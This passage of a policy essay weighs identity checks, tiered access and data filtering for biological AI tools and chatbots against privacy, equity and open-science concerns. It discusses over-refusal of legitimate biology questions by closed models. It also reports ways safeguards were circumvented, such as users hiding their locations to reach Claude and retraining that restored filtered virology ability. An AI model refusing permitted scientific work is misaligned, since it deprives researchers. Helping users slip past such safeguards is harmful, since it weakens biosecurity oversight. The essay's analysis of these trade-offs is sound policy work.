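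In its safety argument, DeepMind measured AlphaFold 3's uplift against tools that were already available. That is the right way to judge a single release, but every open release raises the baseline, so the next model will seem to add little even if the whole series adds a lot.

### What the protein designers promised

Two months before the AlphaFold 3 paper, protein designers published their own position on when to share such tools. *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), also known as Responsible AI x Biodesign, grew out of an October 2023 summit at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. The first signatories were more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries, including the Nobel laureate Frances Arnold, the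 geneticist George Church and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. David Baker, the institute's director, also signed, and won a Nobel Prize later that year.

By April 2025, 186 people had signed the text as individuals, and their institutions did not have to endorse it. GeekWire reported that no Google DeepMind researchers were among the early signatories. Two were on the list by April 2025.

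The ten commitments are voluntary. Signatories promise to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, to evaluate their software for security risks, to report concerning practices, and to buy synthetic DNA only from sellers that screen orders. They also promise to help improve that screening.

They start from the view that developers should share their tools. They support limits on access only when a system has "identified meaningful and unresolved risks", and they warn against using safety as "an unjustified excuse to limit open science". AlQuraishi is on the list, as is Sergey Ovchinnikov, who wrote the AlphaFold 3 letter with nine others. Demanding AlphaFold 3's code was consistent with these principles, because DeepMind itself had found no material risk.

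The signatories want the main control at DNA synthesis because a protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. A check at that point works whether the designer used an open model, a closed one or no AI at all, and it doesn't restrict the software for everyone else. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, listed as a supporter, argued for regulating synthesis machines instead of AI research, according to DailyAI. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* goes further than the original commitments by calling for screening and logging of all synthesised DNA.

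This argument is strong for protein design, but it depends on sellers catching dangerous orders, which nearly all of them failed to do in the MIT test. The promise to use only careful sellers doesn't bind other people who download the signatories' software. DNA screening also doesn't stop someone who already has a pathogen from getting advice on growing it, which a general chatbot can give.

An early commentary, *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, found that the commitments contained many principles but relatively few concrete actions. The commitments leave developers to decide which risks are meaningful. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, the report of a January 2025 workshop, added more specific recommendations, including DNA screening that can handle AI-designed sequences and a closer assessment of the risks and benefits of particular capabilities.

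### Do open models make identity checks futile?

Critics of identity checks can cite AlphaFold 3 to argue that the checks would slow down honest researchers and reduce their privacy without stopping people with bad intentions, who would download an open model instead.

The Global Risk Index, compiled by the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified 1,107 biological AI tools from 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that 82.5% of the 57 had at least one open component, and that 61.5% of those the analysts classed as potentially dangerous were fully open.

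The index found no correlation between how useful a tool might be for misuse and how hard it was to obtain, so developers were not generally restricting access to the riskier tools more tightly. Academic career incentives may be part of the reason. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), written by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, says that these committees reward open code and open weights.

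The critics are right about a vetted service that offers only one of these open tools. But having a potentially dangerous tool is not the same as being able to make a weapon. Chan and colleagues write that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with laboratory tests to confirm that it works. The closest result they describe is 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, which researchers designed with the Evo models. Specialised tools also require scientific expertise, as DeepMind pointed out in its AlphaFold 3 assessment, but a general model may be able to supply it. Chan and colleagues report that Claude has designed new proteins on its own, and that laboratory tests confirmed that they bind to their targets. Someone who can't operate a protein design tool might get a closed general model to do it, so vetting that model's users can matter even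 when the tool itself is free.

For general models, the critics' argument depends on how good open models are at the tasks that worry providers. Anthropic's worry about skilled users began with its 2026 models, so it would still have good reason to vet biologists if an open-weight model had only caught up with Claude Opus 4, from 2025. It would have much less reason if one matched Fable 5 in biology. General test scores can't show how close an open model is, because a model may do well in mathematics or programming and still lag in virology, especially if its developer left virology out of the training data.

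Even a temporary lead has some value if governments and DNA sellers use the time to strengthen other defences. The new US policy on DNA screening, for example, will not be fully in force until October 2027, 16 months after Fable 5 came out. Anthropic's lead will last until then only if open-weight developers take at least that long to catch up. After AlphaFold 3 came out, it took about six months before companies could use an open model with similar reported accuracy, and 21 months before the developers of a fully open model reported beating it. General models are much more expensive to copy. OpenDDE has 655 million parameters, and its developers trained it mostly on 400 processors, far fewer than a leading chatbot needs. But once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't take them back.

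Closed models may also remain more attractive because they are stronger and easier to use. The scientists Anthropic blocked in 2026 are some evidence for this. They hid their locations and purposes to use older Claude models, although they could have downloaded an open model without hiding anything. They may have used open models too, but they evidently thought Claude was worth the extra effort. A provider has a chance to notice such users, which it would not have if they worked entirely on their own machines.

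### Leaving dangerous data out of training

A developer can also publish a model but try to make it bad at dangerous tasks by removing the relevant data before training. Unlike an identity check, this would guard against misuse of a model that anyone can download.

Filtering training data weakens biological models. ESM3, a protein model trained without viral data, did substantially worse on tasks involving viruses, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life, showed a similar loss after its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, from its training data.

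Anyone who has the weights can try to restore the ability that filtering removed. Researchers outside the original project trained Evo 2 further on data from viruses that infect humans, and it regained some of that ability. Chan and colleagues describe the result as modest: the model became somewhat able to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. They conclude that filtering alone can't prevent someone from adapting a model for harmful purposes. It still makes misuse harder, because that person needs suitable data, computing power and the skill to retrain a model. Amateurs are unlikely to have these, but a state programme would. Filtering out data on human viruses also makes a model less useful to people developing vaccines.

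The Evo 2 result shows why the supply of data matters. In a February 2026 policy article in *Science*, Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues proposed controlling the most sensitive datasets before anyone trains a model on them. Their Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels, run from BDL-0 to BDL-4, with controls added at each level. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, the controls would apply mainly to new virology data, especially measurements that link changes in a pathogen's genes to how easily it spreads, how severe a disease it causes or how well it escapes immunity. Most biological data would stay open. Bloomfield and colleagues cite health databases such as the US All of Us programme and Britain's OpenSAFELY as evidence that scientists can work with restricted data.

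The proposal would still require vetting people, but at an earlier stage and far fewer of them, because the group training models on detailed virology data is small compared with the number of biologists who use chatbots. The plan can't recall data that is already public, and its controls would hinder scientists who need to share viral data quickly and widely during an outbreak. It also offers less protection against general models, which learn much of their biology from ordinary papers and textbooks.

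### When the futility argument succeeds

An identity check on a closed model is useless against someone who can run an open model without expert help, if the open model does the dangerous part of the work about as well and retraining can restore whatever its developer removed. Open structure-prediction models already come close to meeting these conditions. An ID check on AlphaFold 3 would hardly inconvenience an attacker, who could use Protenix or OpenDDE instead.

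Skilled users with money and equipment, such as scientists in a state weapons programme, can meet the conditions most easily. An amateur is more likely to need a capable general model that explains each step and operates the specialised tools. Checks on closed models therefore become less useful against experts first, and Anthropic's concern about its 2026 models is largely about experts.

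## Proposals for tiered access, and the privacy and equity objections

A developer can check users only while it controls the model, so proposals for tiered access start with how the developer releases it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has the most detailed plan for biological AI tools, which it calls managed access. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) rates each tool by how much it could help someone cause harm, and the rating determines who may use the tool and in what form.

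### NTI's four risk levels

Carter and Butchello accept weaker checks for people who send requests to a hosted model through an application programming interface (API) than for people who download the full model, including its code, training data and weights. Their reason is that an API host can notice unusual use, question the user and refuse requests, while someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and pass it on.

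| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download it | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model trained on many kinds of sequences, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that avoid existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
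| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new experiments on variants | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

A tool's rating goes up if its developers trained it on new experimental data, if it can produce designs unlike anything known, or if it works across many organisms. Ideally, biosecurity experts would also judge how likely an attacker is to succeed with it. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many developers have no access to such experts, so developers would often rate their own tools. That is a weakness, because publishing openly helps developers' careers and so gives them a reason to rate their tools low.

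To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with a proper interest in these tools. An institutional email address or membership of a relevant group can show that link. If users also need a reason for access, the host confirms their identity more firmly, by a call or a government ID, and looks for signs that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications or an employer with a relevant mission. If access is for a specific project, the host checks funding documents or institutional oversight and may contact a colleague who knows the plans. DNA sellers often ask for more than this, including a biosafety officer's signature, when a customer orders a dangerous sequence.

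Carter and Butchello argue that hosted access can widen use as well as restrict it. Anyone can download an open model, but running it takes computing power and technical skill that many laboratories lack. An API can supply the computing power and make the tool easier to use. This argument is convincing for a small laboratory with no suitable hardware, provided that someone pays for the hosting. Carter and Butchello want research funders to offer developers free or cheap computing for hosting. Hosting is less useful to scientists who want to inspect or rebuild a model, as the critics of AlphaFold 3 did. Their framework treats peer review and further development as legitimate reasons for fuller access.

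*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that AI coding agents can reproduce some functions of some tools from published descriptions, so withholding a tool's code does not guarantee control over its capabilities.

### CEPI's attempt to apply the idea

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, plans to use managed access for an AI platform called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine. The platform would help with tasks from tracking pathogens to designing vaccines and submitting them to regulators. In *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Carter and Olsen explain that users will face stricter verification for riskier data and tools. Carter is also the lead author of the NTI framework and advises CEPI on biosecurity, so the plan isn't independent support for NTI's approach.

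The plan does show how identity checks could fit into a larger system. CEPI already has to control access to clinical records, human genomes and companies' proprietary data, and it expects users who need the full platform to sign legal agreements, which it can also use for biosecurity. It also plans to set clear criteria for access in advance, which matters in an outbreak, when a laboratory may need a tool within hours.

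In March 2026 CEPI and the World Health Organization's Africa office held a workshop in Nairobi. Participants wanted representative and transparent bodies to oversee decisions about who counts as a trusted user, and wanted those decisions to take account of local circumstances. CEPI says it is already developing the platform's governance, but technical work has only just begun, so nobody knows yet whether the platform can vet people fairly and quickly.

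### Know your scientist

In February 2026 Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, proposed a system modelled on the rules against money laundering. As part of their KYC checks, banks refuse people on sanctions lists. An unusual transfer prompts a person to investigate, and the bank may then let it through. The proposal has three tiers:

- **Institutions vouch for researchers.** A scientist applies through their university, company or hospital, which confirms their identity, role and intended use. The host decides which institutions it trusts.
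- **The host screens outputs.** Software compares the sequences a tool generates with known pathogens and looks for hazardous functions.
- **The host monitors behaviour over time.** It looks for repeated flags or use that does not match the declared research, and a person reviews the case before the host suspends anyone.

Feldman and colleagues give the example of two users who generate sequences resembling viral proteins. One has declared that they are developing an influenza vaccine. The software flags the sequences, a reviewer sees that they fit the project, and the work continues. The other has declared that they are studying mitochondrial genomes, the DNA in the parts of a cell that produce energy. Virus-like sequences don't fit that purpose, so the host investigates further.

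The example shows why a host should ask about purpose even though it cannot verify the answer. The host can compare the user's later behaviour with the purpose they declared. But a dishonest user would do better to declare vaccine research from the start, and the host then depends on the institution to know whether that person works on vaccines.

The comparison with banking is useful but limited. Feldman and colleagues point out that payment systems handle enormous volumes despite identity checks, which shows that checks need not stop ordinary business, but not how much crime they prevent. Banks can also learn what suspicious behaviour looks like from many cases of fraud and money laundering. Attempts to make biological weapons are rare, so an AI company would have few confirmed cases to learn from and could easily mistake unusual science for misuse.

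In the preprint, Feldman and colleagues described a shift from inspecting content to verifying users. *Know your scientist*, the version published in a journal in April, describes verification as a supplement to content checks. The later position is better because two of the three tiers depend on what users do after they gain access.

### Matching the check to the question

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes an approach better suited to general chatbots. The provider sorts the model's answers into categories and sets a check for each, rather than vetting someone for a whole tool. In his example, basic biology needs no check, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR need an ID, and detailed knowledge of viral surface proteins needs a biosafety certificate. Most users would never have to prove their identity or credentials. Existing services can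 do the basic identity check for a one-time cost of under $2 per user.

Wybitul's strongest argument concerns requests that providers already refuse. If a provider offers verification only for those requests, legitimate users can accept the refusal, as they do now, or prove who they are and get an answer. They lose nothing by having the choice, and safety need not suffer if the check is strict enough.

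Wybitul wants AI providers to require verification for answers that are now open to everyone on some dual-use topics, because an attacker can divide a harmful project into questions that look innocent individually. He estimates that even a crude system covering every pathogen-related question would affect only 0.85% of queries. But virologists ask far more of those questions than other people, so for them the inconvenience could be constant.

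The approach also requires a classifier that can reliably recognise the categories. This is probably easier for written virology questions than for newly designed proteins, whose functions Feldman and colleagues think current software cannot predict well enough. Wybitul's $2 figure covers the ID check but not any vetting of the user's laboratory.

### Privacy

An identity check creates a record that someone can steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' government ID photos, which the contractor held to review appeals about users' ages. An AI provider may also hold months of a biologist's questions that reveal an unpublished discovery, a company's next drug or work on a controversial pathogen. Wybitul acknowledges that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks.

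Some scientists may also fear the people who can lawfully obtain the records. One specialist interviewed for the NTI framework warned that researchers might hesitate to identify themselves in case their interests made them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Others thought foreign scientists might struggle to use a platform run by the US government.

The best reply to the privacy objection is that a provider can verify people without keeping their documents. An institution or specialist service can check a person's passport and tell the provider only that they passed. Wybitul also recommends privacy-preserving systems for logging and auditing. For confidential projects, a provider can run its monitoring on the customer's computers, as Anthropic is preparing to do for some organisations.

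These measures greatly reduce the damage from a stolen database. They can't make users anonymous, because an investigator who finds a dangerous pattern must be able to link it to a person. Providers can still limit who may make that link and on what grounds.

### Equity

Carter and Butchello concede that tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Users describe the problem in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum. A virologist in Taiwan could not apply for trusted access because they had no institutional account. They pay for a personal one because, they write, "the university does not have budget to purchase the OpenAI account". The user who started the discussion worries about scientists in Brazil, who already have less access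 to computing, software and laboratory supplies.

In the same discussion, a doctoral student in the United States who had already given OpenAI an ID asks why individuals can't apply. The student suggests an annual review of a person's background, qualifications and publications, but admits that background checks would be easier for US citizens than for colleagues abroad. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, another forum user, csernab, had the impression that trusted access was available only in the US or was hard for individuals to get. These complaints are anonymous and come from people who chose to post, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is. They are consistent with OpenAI's published rules, which require applications to come from an organisation.

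One reply is to let an established institution vouch for an independent researcher or a start-up, as Feldman and colleagues propose. The journal version of their paper adds that a third party could vet small firms for a fee. But a sponsor could lose its own access if the newcomer misbehaves, so it has good reason to refuse strangers. Feldman and colleagues would also treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. That would penalise people for lacking contacts, including biologists at community laboratories, where members of the public share equipment.

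NTI's criteria are easier for such people to meet, because a relevant group can replace an employer and a reasonable explanation can replace missing publications. This works only if a person reads the explanation, which one of NTI's interviewees urged. Wybitul suggests manual approval for users who cannot get a certificate in their country. Human review costs more than an automated check, and someone else has to pay for it if applicants can't.

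Limits by nationality are harder to defend. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that a US directive barred all foreign nationals from Claude Fable, including its own foreign employees in the US, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. To comply, the company suspended the model for everyone, then restored access on 1 July, according to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026). The directive shut out foreign biologists even though it reportedly followed a warning about a way around the model's safeguards, not a judgement about those biologists.

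Country limits don't reliably keep out dishonest users either. The researchers that Anthropic blocked over possible weapons work had bypassed its regional restrictions, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026).

### Borrowed credentials and insiders

A malicious user can also gain access under someone else's name, through a borrowed account or a front institution. Checking with a second contact at the institution can expose a false claim, and monitoring may reveal a sudden change in how an account is used. Feldman and colleagues concede that well-resourced states could still set up convincing institutions, and they see deterring people who act alone as the main benefit of their system.

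Insiders are harder to screen out, because everything they tell the provider about themselves may be true. In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to US journalists and politicians, and five people died. The US Department of Justice concluded in 2010 that the sender was a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory. He had died in 2008 without standing trial, and a National Research Council review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

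If the department was right, the attacker would have passed every entry check described here. He had a real name, a respected employer and decades of relevant work. He also worked on anthrax vaccines, so he resembled the influenza researcher in Feldman and colleagues' example. A reviewer would approve that researcher's flagged sequences. Monitoring might have caught requests that his vaccine work did not require, but only if the reviewer understood that work well enough to notice.

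Supporters reply that checks still help if they catch less well-placed attackers and leave a record of the others. Feldman and colleagues cite the Federal Select Agent Program, under which the government assesses people who want to work with certain dangerous pathogens, while their institutions control daily access. They accept that no access system fully solves the insider problem. In the preprint, they said that slow, careful misuse was difficult to detect. They dropped that sentence from the journal version, where they stress the consequences for the insider's reputation and access, which would hardly deter somebody prepared to kill.

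### Who hears an appeal?

A company that refuses a biologist may be wrong, and it may also have a commercial interest in the field. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals and deadlines for review to each host. They also want hosts to share lists of excluded users, so that someone who loses access to one service can't move to another. A mistake by one company could then shut a scientist out of most of the leading tools. In the journal version, they reduce this danger by suggesting that hosts share only specific findings, such as confirmed misrepresentation, but they still don't say who would correct a false finding.

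Governments would not necessarily make these decisions more fairly. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down its models in June. It contrasts companies' commercial incentives with the risk that governments will make secretive decisions with little public approval.

A third possibility is outside review. After the Microsoft-led study of DNA screening, the team restricted its sensitive data and methods. Researchers apply for access to the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, where an expert committee considers their identity, affiliation and intended use, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. A similar committee could hear appeals against AI companies' decisions. It would need far more staff than one handling requests about a single study, but it would examine only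 disputed cases. It should be able to see the company's reasons and order a new decision, since an appeal that returns to the same reviewer with no new evidence achieves little.

### A calculation with invented numbers

The acceptable number of wrongful refusals depends on what the check prevents. In an invented example, 100,000 people apply for advanced biology help and five are malicious. A check rejects four of the five and 3% of everyone else, so it turns away about 3,000 legitimate people. A rejected applicant then has only about a 1 in 750 chance of being malicious, which is a good reason not to put people on a shared exclusion list just because they failed the check.

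Suppose each wrongful rejection costs $2,000 in lost work, for a total of $6 million. Suppose also that access would give each malicious applicant an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. Each malicious applicant given access would then add $10 million in expected harm, so stopping four of them would avert $40 million.

| Invented case | Expected harm averted | Cost to legitimate applicants |
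|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $40 million | $6 million |
| The extra chance of an attack is ten times smaller | $4 million | $6 million |
| Rejected attackers can get 90% of the help elsewhere | $4 million | $6 million |
| As in the row above, but appeals or sponsorship readmit 2,400 legitimate people and one attacker | $3 million | $1.2 million |

The check is worthwhile in the first case but not in the next two. It is worthwhile again when most wrongly rejected people can regain access on appeal. The last row omits the cost of hearing appeals, which would have to stay below $1.8 million for the check to remain worthwhile.

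Honest people can use alternatives too. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), open-weight models answered a question about preparing clinical samples that Claude Opus 5.5 had refused. If such models made up for half of what legitimate applicants lost, the cost in the third row would fall to $3 million, and the identity check would narrowly pass.

An average rejection rate can hide large differences between groups. The same 3,000 rejections could consist of 1% of 90,000 applicants at well-known institutions and 21% of 10,000 applicants elsewhere. The calculation also treats all five attackers as equally dangerous, but the one who gets through is quite likely to be the insider with the most skill. If so, the check prevents less harm than the table suggests.

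In these comparisons, the alternative to the check is admitting everyone. If the alternative is blocking everyone, as Anthropic nearly did for biology when it launched Fable 5, the same check gives about 97,000 legitimate people access and lets in one attacker. If access is worth $2,000 to each legitimate person, the total benefit is about $194 million, compared with $10 million in expected harm.
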